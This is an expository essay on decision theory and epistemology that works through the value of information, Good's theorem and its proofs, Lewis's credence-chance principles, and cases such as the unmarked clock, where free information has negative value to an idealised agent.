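# What information and novelty are worth to an optimal agent that predicts perfectly

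## Three kinds of perfect knowledge, and what it is to value information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect a choice to turn out if it learns something before choosing. The idea is easiest to apply to people who reason sensibly but don't know some fact that matters to them. Philosophers and computer scientists also work with idealised agents that reason or predict without error, and it is much less clear what information could be worth to such agents. If a shop sold tomorrow's newspaper today, with tomorrow's weather, match results and closing prices in it, most people would pay a good deal for a copy, but it is less obvious what someone who already knew tomorrow's results would pay.

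The value of a newspaper to a buyer who already knows its contents depends on what "already knows" covers and what the buyer wants the newspaper for, so the obvious answer, nothing, may be wrong.

### Credence, expected utility and the price of a newspaper

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesian epistemology is the theory of how credences should behave, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents its two main norms.

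One norm covers credences at a single time. They must obey the laws of probability, so that none is negative and the credences in a complete set of rival possibilities add up to 1. Perhaps the most influential argument for this is about money. Take an agent with credence 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation, who treats her credences as acceptable prices. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She has now spent $105, exactly one ticket will pay, and she loses $5 whatever happens. (Someone who hates gambling might refuse both tickets, which is a real objection to reading credences off bets.)

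The other norm, conditionalization, covers change over time. On learning e, the agent replaces her credence in any hypothesis h by her earlier credence in h given e:

$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h \text{ and } e)}{P(e)}$$

She assigns probability zero to every possibility that e rules out, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If she thought one remaining possibility was twice as likely as another, she still does, because e alone gives her no reason to change that ratio.

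To get from belief to action she needs utilities, numbers for how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the utility of its outcome in each possible state, weighted by her credence in that state and summed. An ideal agent, in the standard theory, takes the act with the highest total. Here is a case with two states, rain and dry, and two acts:

| | Rain (credence 0.4) | Dry (credence 0.6) | Expected utility |
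|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 70 | 50 | 58 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 | 60 |

Without the newspaper, she leaves the umbrella at home and expects a utility of 60. With the newspaper, which she trusts completely, she will carry the umbrella if it forecasts rain (70) and leave it if it forecasts a dry day (100). Before reading it, she therefore expects 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 100 = 88. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after a signal minus the expected utility of choosing without it, before deducting whatever is given up to get the signal. Here it is 88 − 60 = 28, so she should not give up more than 28 units of utility for the newspaper.

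The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* gives two properties of this quantity. It is never negative, because an agent can always ignore the information; the statistician I. J. Good published a short general proof in 1967. It is zero if the same act is best whatever the signal is. If the umbrella were weightless, so that carrying it on a dry day was worth 100 instead of 50, she would carry it regardless. The newspaper would then be worth nothing to her as a guide to action, although she would learn just as much about the weather from it.

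In the textbook's umbrella example, the agent already has a forecast and expects a utility of 77 with it. Knowing the actual weather would raise that to 91, so the value of knowing the weather is 14, the amount it adds to what the agent can already expect with the forecast.

Decision analysts describe the best possible signal by imagining its source. In the engineering lecture notes *Value of Information*, Gross calls an expert's information perfect if it is always correct, and treats such an expert as a clairvoyant. The clairvoyant in these notes sells information, whereas in the newspaper question the clairvoyant is the buyer.

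### One fair coin

"Already knows" could mean at least three different things, and a coin toss is enough to show the differences. Suppose tomorrow's paper will report the result of a toss that takes place at noon. The coin is fair, so it has an objective chance of one half of landing heads. This chance is a feature of the toss itself and would be the same whatever anyone believed about it. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, David Lewis used a series of questions about such a coin to work out how credence and chance should fit together. His numbers can also be used for a single agent who is given a different kind of perfect knowledge each time.

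The first kind of perfect knowledge is logical omniscience, which means that the agent believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what she believes. She knows at once that a fair coin has about a 16% chance (330 in 2,048) of landing heads exactly seven times in eleven tosses. But she can't know by deduction alone that this coin is fair, because that is a fact about the world. She might divide her belief as in Lewis's last question, with credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads is then the weighted average, 62%. She is uncertain because she lacks evidence about the coin, not because she has made an error.

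An agent with known chances has credences equal to the true objective probabilities, but she does not know which outcome will occur. Her credence in heads is 50%. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, an agent who is sure that the chance of an outcome is x should believe in that outcome to degree x, provided the rest of her evidence is "admissible", meaning that it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. Lewis considered a coin that has a displaced centre of mass and has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. He argued that if the agent somehow remains certain that the chance this time is 50%, her credence should stay at 50% too, though he allowed that remaining certain might be unreasonable. On his account, even a complete record of the world up to noon, including the structure of the coin and everything near it, would not ordinarily change her credence.

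An agent with foreknowledge assigns credence 1 to every truth about what will happen. If a coin is going to land heads, she is certain of heads, but she can still think the coin is fair. In Lewis's example, an agent hears in the afternoon from a fairly reliable witness that the noon toss came up heads. Her credence in heads should be close to 100%, though she remains just as sure that the chance just before noon was 50%. Credence can also differ from chance before the toss, if evidence somehow arrives from the future. Lewis mentioned "seers with foreknowledge of what chance will bring", and Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, imagines a reliable crystal ball that shows heads. Anyone who has looked into it should have a credence in heads near 1, whatever the chance.

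How surprised is she in each case? A common measure is surprisal, minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an event to which she gave probability one half carries one bit. Suppose the coin will in fact land heads:

| What the agent has | Credence in heads | Surprisal if heads | Surprisal if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
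| Logical omniscience, chances uncertain | 0.62 | 0.69 bits | 1.40 bits |
| Known chances | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Foreknowledge | 1 | 0 | (will not happen) |

When her credence in heads is 0.62, heads surprises her less than it would if she knew the coin was fair, but her average surprisal, weighted by the true chances, is higher: 1.04 bits instead of exactly 1. Learning the chances therefore reduces her average surprisal to 1 bit, the minimum for any agent without evidence about the outcome itself. Only foreknowledge of the outcome would eliminate her surprise.

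If every chance were 1 or 0, knowing the chances would amount to knowing the outcomes. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* describes a position on which the chance of heads in a deterministic world is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it does not. Lewis thought a real toss was chancy, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance, and he offered radioactive decay as an example to anyone who doubted that the odds could be exactly even. Classical statistical mechanics, which explains why ice cubes melt in hot water, assigns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to events that the underlying mechanics fully determines, and Meacham argues that these are genuine chances. Whether or not he is right, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that an agent who knows the exact microstate of each toss, and can predict from it, already knows how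 the coin will land, so she has foreknowledge. But knowing all the probabilities amounts to knowing what will happen only if they are all 1 or 0.

### Why certainty does not move

Foreknowledge has a formal consequence that takes two lines to prove. Suppose the agent is already certain of e, so that P(e) = 1. Then P(h and not-e) = 0, which makes P(h and e) equal to P(h), and

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h \text{ and } e)}{P(e)} = \frac{P(h)}{1} = P(h)$$

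Learning e leaves her credence in h exactly where it was, and h can be any hypothesis at all.

No evidence an agent thinks possible can lower a credence of 1 either, because if P(h) = 1, then P(h given e) = 1 for every e to which she gives positive credence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a looser rule of updating, on which an agent can learn without becoming certain of anything. But a review of Michael Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties* points out that Jeffrey's rule still gives her no way to lower a credence of 1. The reviewer gives the example of someone who was certain yesterday what she had for dinner and has since forgotten. She presumably should not be certain today, but neither rule lets her become less certain. An agent with foreknowledge therefore needs a memory that does not fail, or the formalism will misdescribe her.

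Certainty is also not enough for foreknowledge. An agent who gave credence 1 to heads and then saw tails would have infinite surprisal, and conditionalizing would require her to divide by zero. Lewis wanted a reasonable agent's initial credences to be zero only for the impossible, because someone who starts with zero credence in a real possibility will refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. Foreknowledge avoids this danger by definition, since an agent who has it gives credence 1 only to truths. The definition allows her to get it from any source, including a crystal ball.

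### Surprise, novelty and wanting something for its own sake

In everyday speech, "surprising" and "new" mean nearly the same thing. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that confusing the two has muddled much of psychology and neuroscience. They define surprise as a mismatch between what an agent expected and what happened. They call a thing novel if the agent has not met it, or anything close to it, before. A locked car door is familiar, but it still surprises someone who thinks she has just pressed the unlock button.

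Something can be novel without being surprising if the agent foresees it. An agent who has never seen the sea, but knows in every detail what she will see when she reaches the coast tomorrow, will meet something new there with a surprisal of zero. Barto and his co-authors suspect that surprise may always accompany novelty, at least in an agent that is always predicting something, because it will have been expecting something other than the novel item. Their reasoning assumes that nobody could have predicted the novel item, which isn't true of an agent with foreknowledge. One could object that such a detailed forecast is itself a kind of memory, so the sea is no longer new to her when she arrives. That depends on whether novelty concerns what she has met or what she can already represent. From here on, something is novel to an agent if she has not met it before, even if she foresaw it.

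Surprisal also differs from information gain, which is how far a signal moves the agent's credences. Information gain is usually measured by relative entropy, the sum over all hypotheses of the new credence times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old. Barto and colleagues repeat the standard example of a television screen showing white noise. Each frame is very improbable, so its surprisal is very high, but a viewer who has settled on the hypothesis "random noise" learns nothing more about what she is watching. When the agent with Lewis's divided opinions sees the coin land heads, her credences in its three possible chances go from 27%, 22% and 51% to about 22%, 12% and 66%, an information gain of 0.07 bits. If she had known from the start that the coin was fair, heads would have had a surprisal of one bit, but she would have learned nothing about the coin's chance.

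None of these quantities is by itself a reason to want anything. In the umbrella calculation, the newspaper had instrumental value, meaning value as a means to something else, because it led to a better choice about an umbrella. But people also buy newspapers because they like reading them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains this other kind of value, intrinsic value, by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually there is no further answer, and the last thing reached is good for its own sake. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* notes that this is also called terminal value.

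Philosophers have held that many things are valuable for their own sake. The moral philosopher William Frankena's list, one of the longest, includes knowledge and "adventure and novelty", though it has no separate entry for surprise. Whether he was right about what is good is a question for ethics. The theory of choice requires only that an agent could want such things for their own sake, and it could, because a utility function can attach value to any outcome, including having read something new or been surprised by it.

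Suppose a buyer already knows tomorrow's results. How much she would pay for tomorrow's newspaper depends on which of the three kinds of knowledge she has, and on whether she wants the paper to help her make a decision, for the surprise, for the novelty, or for the reading itself.

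## A bet on a horse, with and without foreknowledge

A gambler wants the racing page of tomorrow's newspaper only as a guide to betting. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer used a racehorse called Eclipse to ask why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view, Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the news that the champion jockey will ride him, and another relative to that news plus all the other relevant evidence. Each is correct relative to its own evidence, so the view gives no reason to use the second when betting. I. J. Good replied in 1967 that the reason is practical. Someone making a choice can never expect to gain by ignoring free evidence,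 and can often expect to lose.

### What the result is worth

Suppose a bet on Eclipse pays 1 if he wins and costs 1 if he loses, and the gambler can also decline to bet, which leaves her with 0. Treat these numbers as utilities. If her credence in a win is p, betting has an expected utility of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is above zero only when p is above 0.5. Without the newspaper she therefore expects 2p − 1 or 0, whichever is larger. With the newspaper she will bet if Eclipse is going to win and decline if he isn't, so she expects p. The value of perfect information is the difference:

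$$V = p - \max(0,\, 2p-1) = \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

| Credence in a win | Expected utility without the result | Expected utility with it | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula multiplies the probability that she would otherwise make the wrong choice by the 1 she saves or wins by correcting it. At 0.6 she would have bet, so knowing the result saves her a loss of 1 with probability 0.4. The gambler in the last row has the highest expected winnings from the race but would pay nothing for the newspaper.

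Most racing information is not perfectly reliable. Suppose her credence in a win is 0.6 and a tipster offers a forecast. She thinks he will forecast a win with probability 0.6, which would raise her credence to 0.8, and a loss with probability 0.4, which would lower it to 0.3. Weighted by their probabilities, these credences average 0.6, as they must if she conditionalizes. She will bet if he forecasts a win, with an expected gain of 0.6, and decline if he forecasts a loss, with a gain of 0. Before hearing him she therefore expects to gain 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.2 from betting without his advice, so the tip is worth 0.16.

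All of this value comes from the forecasts of a loss, since she would have bet without a forecast. With probability 0.28 he forecasts a loss and Eclipse loses, which saves her 1. With probability 0.12 he forecasts a loss and Eclipse wins, so she misses a gain of 1. The difference is again 0.16. If his forecasts were vaguer and could only move her credence to 0.65 or 0.55, she would bet whichever forecast she heard, and the forecast would be worth nothing.

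### Good's theorem and its proof

Good proved that the value of information is never negative in a decision of this kind, whatever the number of acts, states and signals. He used Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which the agent's act and the state of the world together determine the outcome, and the agent maximises expected utility. His result requires the signal to be free. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds the conditions that what the agent learns must be true and that her possible signals must form a partition, so that exactly one is true in each state of the world.

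Good also relied on unstated assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that getting the signal must not change the state of the world in any way that matters, or change the acts available. In his example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it, and he checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the best act. An agent who updates correctly but then compulsively picks the worst option would do better without the signal.

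The proof needs some notation. Write P(h) for the agent's credence in state h, U(a, h) for the utility of act a in that state, and e for a possible signal. Define

$$g(a,e) = P(e)\sum_h P(h \mid e)\,U(a,h)$$

The quantity g(a, e) is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from cases where signal e arrives. Summing it over all signals gives the ordinary expected utility of a, because the probabilities P(e)P(h given e) sum to P(h).

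An agent who chooses without the signal has to pick one act to cover every case, so she expects the maximum of the sums, max over a of Σ g(a, e). If she waits for the signal, she can pick a different act for each one, and she expects the sum of the maxima, Σ max over a of g(a, e). Now let a\* be the act she would choose without the signal. Whatever e turns out to be, a\* is still available, so the best act after e does at least as well as a\* does:

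$$\max_a g(a,e) \;\ge\; g(a^*,e) \quad \text{for every } e$$

Adding these inequalities over all the signals gives

$$\sum_e \max_a g(a,e) \;\ge\; \sum_e g(a^*,e) \;=\; \max_a \sum_e g(a,e)$$

which is the theorem. For the tip on Eclipse, the quantities g(a, e) are:

| | Forecast of a win | Forecast of a loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in each column | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

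The larger of the two row sums is 0.20, the sum of the column maxima is 0.36, and the tip is worth the difference.

Pettigrew also gives an argument without algebra, from Savage's Sure Thing Principle. If an agent would prefer one option to another on learning that some claim is true, and would also prefer it on learning that the claim is false, she should prefer it now. Whichever way the tip goes, she will think her new choice at least as good as the one she would have made without it, so she should want to hear the tip.

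The theorem isn't obvious, because true information can mislead. In Pettigrew's example, an agent thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her, while going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain. She prefers to stay in, because going out has an expected utility of 7. If she then learns, truly, that it isn't raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10, so she goes out. But it is windy, and she gets 6 instead of 8. It was still reasonable to find out whether it was raining. She had a two-thirds chance of learning that it wasn't and expecting 10, and a one-third chance of learning that it was and getting 8, which averages to about 9.3, more than the 8 she would get by staying in without finding out. The theorem is about this average, calculated from her own credences before she learns anything.

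If the premises fail, free information can lower even the average. This happens in some cases where the possible signals overlap, and in others where rival players behave differently because the agent has looked. The premise that she becomes certain of something is less important. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that the theorem still holds when the agent updates by Jeffrey's rule, so long as she trusts the change. Trusting it means that her current credence in a win, on the supposition that it will become 0.7, is 0.7.

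### Hosiasson, Ramsey and Savage

The earliest of Good's several forerunners to publish was the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who asked in a 1931 paper why people prefer probabilities based on more data. She compared two gamblers who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, one knowing only a general description of each case and the other knowing something more specific. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads with a chance of 0.8 and blue ones with a chance of 0.3. The average is 0.5, so 40 of every hundred coins are red. If a bet on heads wins or loses 1, a gambler who can't see the colours expects to break even over a hundred tosses. One who can see them will bet only on the 40 red coins, and if the frequencies match the chances, she will win 32 times, lose 8 times and finish 24 ahead.

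Hosiasson's first argument assumed that frequencies match probabilities. She wasn't satisfied with it because she saw no necessary connection between the two. Her second argument compared only the sums of expected gains. Pettigrew credits her with the theorem. Torsell is a little more cautious, because she treated one highly structured problem of repeated bets while Good's result is general, but he finds her argument and Good's substantially the same.

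Frank Ramsey wrote a proof in the 1920s that he never published. Skyrms found it among Ramsey's papers in 1986, and it appeared as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey let φ(p) be what an agent with credence p can expect from her best act. He showed that the graph of φ is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. If a signal might move the agent's credence to either of two values, her expectation with the signal lies on the line between the corresponding points on the graph, and her expectation without it lies on the graph directly below. The value of the signal is the gap between these two expectations.

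For Eclipse, the graph of φ(p) is flat at 0 until p reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. The tipster's forecasts would move the gambler's p to 0.3, where φ is 0, or to 0.8, where φ is 0.6. At p = 0.6, the line between these points has a height of 0.36 and the graph has a height of 0.2, so the difference is 0.16, as before. Tomorrow's results would move her p to 0 or 1. The line between those points is the highest that any signal could produce, so perfect information is worth at least as much as any tip. At p = 1, the line meets the graph and the difference is zero.

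Savage independently proved a version of the theorem in chapter 7 of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Good cited treatments by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer from 1961 and by Dennis Lindley from 1965. Nils-Eric Sahlin, who introduced Ramsey's note when it was finally printed, pointed to a discussion by C. S. Peirce from 1876.

### When information is worth nothing

The two sides of the last inequality are equal only if a\* does as well as the best act after each signal. So free information has no value if and only if the same act is optimal after every signal of positive probability, even if other acts tie with it. For example, if a bad forecast would lower the gambler's credence to exactly 0.5, she might well decline to bet after hearing it, but betting would be just as good, so the tip is worth nothing.

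An agent with foreknowledge meets this condition for any bet at any odds. She is already certain which signal she would receive, so only that signal has positive probability, and the act that is best after it is best after every signal she might get.

Information can be worth nothing to other agents too. Taking a free bet on Eclipse, like carrying the weightless umbrella, could never be the wrong choice, whatever the newspaper said. Field and Bonsall (2018), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, describe similar situations in biology, with expected reproduction in place of utility. Information is worth nothing to an animal if its environment is so constant that it could make only one observation, or if it has no useful response to the cue it observes. The same is true if a predator is attacking and only one response offers any chance of survival, however uncertain the animal is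 about everything else. In all these cases, if gathering information takes energy or time, the animal does better without it. Field and Bonsall suggest that this could help explain why animals evolved to be so unresponsive when asleep, though they have not tested the idea.

So an agent who turns down free information about a race may not know who will win. A better test of whether she knows would be to offer her many different bets. If her credence that Eclipse will win is p, she is indifferent to a bet that pays 1 − p if he wins and costs p if he loses, because its expected utility is zero. If she could learn the result before deciding whether to bet, her expected utility would be p(1 − p), which is positive unless p is 0 or 1. Only someone who is certain of the outcome will place no value on learning the result, whatever the bet.

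Refusing to pay for the newspaper wouldn't establish that a gambler has foreknowledge, because she may be certain and wrong. The value of information depends on the agent's own credences, so a gambler who is irrationally convinced that Eclipse will win would also refuse to pay. Someone with better-founded credences might think the newspaper would help her a great deal. An agent with foreknowledge is just as certain, but she is right to decline the newspaper.

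Ramsey avoided most of these complications by assuming that the agent can adjust her act by small amounts. Suppose that instead of betting she has to announce a number x between 0 and 1, and that her utility is 1 minus the square of the difference between x and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Her best announcement is her credence p, so any change in p changes her choice. Learning the result in advance is worth p(1 − p) to her, and even the vague tipster whose forecasts move her only to 0.65 or 0.55 is worth something. In a decision like this, if learning the result is worth nothing to her, she was already certain of it.

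### A limit on what information can be worth

Perfect prediction is an idealisation, and an agent who is almost certain is in much the same position as one who is completely certain only if the stakes are small enough. At a credence of 0.999 that Eclipse will win, learning the result before betting is worth 0.001 to her if a losing bet costs 1. If a losing bet costs 500, she would still bet, since her expected gain of 0.999 − 0.5 is positive, but the result is worth 0.5 to her because it removes a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 500. If the stakes are unlimited, so is the amount an almost certain agent might pay to learn the result.

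If there is a limit, the value must shrink as her uncertainty does. Suppose that every utility lies between 0 and 1. When a signal e changes her credences, let d(e) be the total probability that moves from some states to others:

$$d(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h \left|P(h \mid e) - P(h)\right|$$

Moving that much probability can raise an act's expected utility by at most d(e), a maximum reached when all of it moves from states where the act is worth 0 to states where it is worth 1. Before the signal, no act had a higher expected utility than a\*. So after e she expects at most d(e) more than a\* offered at the start, and on average the signal is worth at most the average of d(e).

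A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects d(e) with information gain. If D(e) is the information gain from signal e, calculated with natural logarithms so that the unit is the nat (one bit is about 0.69 nats), then d(e) is at most the square root of D(e)/2. The average of D(e) over all the signals she might receive is the mutual information between the signal and the state, written I. Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average,

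$$V \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,d(e) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(e)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}I}$$

The mutual information can't exceed the agent's average surprisal about the state, which goes to zero as she approaches certainty. A nearly perfect predictor can therefore gain little from any signal in any decision with utilities in this range.

The bound is loose. Payoffs on Eclipse run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, which doubles the bound. The tipster's forecast carries 0.128 nats of mutual information, so its value can be at most 0.51, and its actual value is 0.16. For the gambler at 0.999, the bound is about 0.13 and the value is 0.001. Field and Bonsall report a related result in biology. When they measure fitness by a lineage's long-term growth rate, the mutual information is itself an upper bound on the value of a cue.

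A signal can carry a lot of information and be worth nothing, so none of this works in reverse. Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, made this point in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). By the usual measure, news of losing everything on the stock market carries as much information as news of having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally probable.

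### Knowing only the chances

Knowing the chances is very different from having foreknowledge. Suppose that instead of backing Eclipse, she can bet on a fair coin landing heads, again winning or losing 1 and again with the option of declining. Her credence in heads is 0.5, which is exactly right, but she would still pay up to 0.5 to learn the result before betting, more than she would pay at any other credence.

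By comparison, the agent in Lewis's example had divided opinions about the chance, which gave her a credence of 0.62 in heads. She expects 0.24 from betting. Her credence that the chance of heads is 80% is 0.51. If she learned the chance before betting, she would bet only if it was 80%, so she would expect 0.51 × 0.6, or about 0.31. Knowing the chance is therefore worth about 0.07 to her, while knowing the result is worth 0.38, so most of the value of foreknowledge remains after she learns the chance.

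Learning the chance might make her willing to pay more to learn the result. If she finds that the coin is fair, the value of the result to her rises from 0.38 to 0.5. If she finds that the chance is 80%, it falls to 0.2. The value falls on average, but each new piece of information isn't always less useful than the last. She can be sure that further information will be worth nothing only when nothing she could still learn would change her choice.

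### What a clairvoyant would pay

In his 1966 paper Howard used an imaginary clairvoyant to put a price on knowledge. A company is bidding for a contract. It thinks its costs could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with equal probability, and that its rivals' lowest bid could be anywhere between 0 and 2. If it bids below its rivals, it wins the contract and earns the difference between its bid and its costs. Otherwise it earns nothing. Its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then worked out how much more it could expect if a perfect clairvoyant revealed one of the unknowns, or both:

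| What the clairvoyant reveals | Expected profit | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | 0 |
| The company's own costs | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The rivals' lowest bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Measured by range, the company is only twice as uncertain about its rivals' bid as about its own costs, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much. Howard attributed this to how much more the company can do once it knows the bid. If it knows the bid to beat, it can decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing its costs only stops it from bidding when the work would lose money.

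Howard compared his clairvoyant to the Carnot engine in thermodynamics, an ideal machine against which engineers can measure real ones. No real investigation can be worth more than perfect information about the same thing, so the company shouldn't spend 1/96 or more on accountants to estimate its costs. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* also uses the value of perfect information as a limit on what to pay for a noisy sensor.

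These are prices that the company would pay, and they measure how much better it would do with the clairvoyant's knowledge than without it. They don't measure what the clairvoyant would pay to learn more. Suppose the company buys its information one piece at a time. If it starts with the rivals' bid, it should pay up to 27/96 for it, and then up to 2/96 to learn its own costs, twice what that information was worth at the beginning. It then knows everything that bears on the decision and should pay nothing for more information. A clairvoyant who bid for the contract herself would start in that position. Her knowledge would be worth 29/96 to her, because she would expect to earn that much less without it, but she should pay nothing to learn more.

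Partial clairvoyance can also do harm. In a follow-up paper of 1967, Howard calculated that learning only its costs would leave the company worse off with probability 7/32, usually because it would lower its bid when its original bid would have won the contract. Learning both unknowns could never leave it worse off, because it would always choose the most profitable bid. In a decision like this one, complete foreknowledge does at least as well as ignorance in every case, not only on average.

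### Why an informed gambler likes big stakes

An agent with foreknowledge should want one kind of variability, a wider spread between the possible payoffs of a bet. Suppose that the gambler has credence 0.5 in Eclipse winning, but knows that she will see the result before she has to bet. If she could win 1 or lose 1, she expects to gain 0.5. If she could win 3 or lose 3, she expects to gain 1.5. The higher stakes help her because she can take the winning bets and decline the losing ones. If she had to choose before seeing the result, or had to bet whatever the result, she would expect 0 at either stake.

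She therefore wants the payoffs to vary more, but this doesn't make her want more information. Seeing the result before she bets is now three times as valuable to her. A tip today would still be worth nothing, even though she is uncertain about the race, because it can't change how she bets once she has seen the result.

The same is true of someone who knows all the results from the beginning. Suppose she can back Eclipse at these odds in a season of a hundred races, and he will win fifty of them. She will bet only on those fifty, so she will finish 50 ahead with stakes of 1 and 150 ahead with stakes of 3. If she can choose between the two seasons, she will choose the one with higher stakes. Someone who saw only that choice might think she enjoyed taking risks, although she already knows how every race will end.

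## An unmarked clock: when an ideal agent should refuse free information

Good proved his theorem for an agent who conditionalizes, maximizes expected utility and learns which of several mutually exclusive signals has arrived. An agent might fail to meet one of these conditions and still seem reasonable. She may then do best to refuse free information, or even to pay someone to keep it from her.

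### Sixty positions and two bets

In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow adapt an example from Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 evenly spaced directions, which we'll number 0 to 59. Someone who glances at the clock can't tell exactly where the hand is. If it points to 53, she can reliably judge only that it points to 52, 53 or 54, and she has the same margin of error everywhere else on the dial. Ahmed and Salow take her evidence to be the strongest claim that she can reliably get right, so a glance rules out all but three neighbouring positions.

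Before looking, she thinks all 60 positions are equally likely. A bet called ODD costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the hand points to an odd number. A bet called EVEN costs the same and pays a dollar if the number is even. Her credence in each outcome is one half, so each bet has an expected value of −10 cents, and she will buy neither if she has to decide without looking.

Now suppose she looks, and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so her credence in an even number rises to 2/3. EVEN now seems worth 6.7 cents more than it costs. She buys it and loses, because 53 is odd.

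| Position of the hand | Positions left open by the glance | Credence in odd | Bet she buys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 51, 52, 53 | 2/3 | ODD | −60 cents |
| 53 | 52, 53, 54 | 1/3 | EVEN | −60 cents |
| 54 | 53, 54, 55 | 2/3 | ODD | −60 cents |

Odd and even numbers alternate around the dial, so the same thing happens at every position. She can work out in advance that she is certain to lose 60 cents if she glances, while her expected payoff is 0 if she doesn't. The information is therefore worth −60 cents.

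She can't deduce where the hand is from the positions her glance leaves open, because she doesn't know which positions those are. A glance leaves open 51, 52 and 53 only if the hand is at 52, so if she knew that hers had left open those three, she could deduce that the hand was at 52 and buy EVEN. But as far as she can tell, the hand might be at 53, in which case her glance would have left open 52, 53 and 54.

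Good's proof doesn't apply to her, because her possible signals overlap. His formula would still value the glance at +6.7 cents, which is what she will think her bet is worth once she has looked. Her credence in odd is equally likely to become 1/3 or 2/3, and these average to her current 1/2. But the condition Skyrms reported, that she should trust the change, fails because her present credence in odd, given that it will rise to 2/3, is zero.

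### Can she tell what her evidence is?

One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is, so Ahmed and Salow must have misdescribed the case. They reply that this view is natural, but it conflicts with their description of what one learns from an unmarked clock, which is also natural. They don't try to settle which is right. They are arguing against the idea that looking before you leap is obviously good advice when looking is free, and it can't be obvious if it depends on a disputed claim about perception. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether the theorem is false of any ideal agent.

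Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, points out that one can reject the clock example by denying the principle about margins of error, and he offers an example that doesn't rely on it. An agent is about to look at a wall and smell it. She is 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. She thinks there is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. So she is certain that at most one of her senses will be fooled.

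If the wall is red sandalwood, she learns this and her credence in it rises to 1. If it is white sandalwood, she learns only that it is sandalwood, and she can't tell that she has failed to learn its colour, because it looks red. She can still rule out ordinary wood, so her credence in red sandalwood rises from 0.99 to about 0.995. The perfume has the same effect. Her credence therefore rises whatever the wall is like, and she knows beforehand that it will.

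Suppose she must choose between a guaranteed payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and 0 otherwise. She now prefers the guaranteed payment, since the bet is worth 0.99 to her. After inspecting the wall she will always take the bet, so the inspection is worth 0.99 − 0.9925 = −0.0025 by her present credences.

In this example, whenever she has learned something, her evidence includes the fact that she has learned it. She can't always tell when she has not learned something, which is a much more ordinary limitation. Das assumes that seeing a red wall can give her the evidence that the wall is red. One could insist that her evidence is only ever that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. She would then have the same evidence in all three cases, her credence would stay at 0.99, and the example would not contradict the theorem. But on this view, people who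 look at a wall can learn about it only by inference from how it seems.

Another objection to the clock is that an agent who doesn't know what her evidence supports can't act on it. Ahmed and Salow reply with an example from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A dog tracking its quarry comes to a place where three paths meet, smells that the quarry has not taken two of them, and sets off down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief about the quarry, though it doesn't know it has beliefs.

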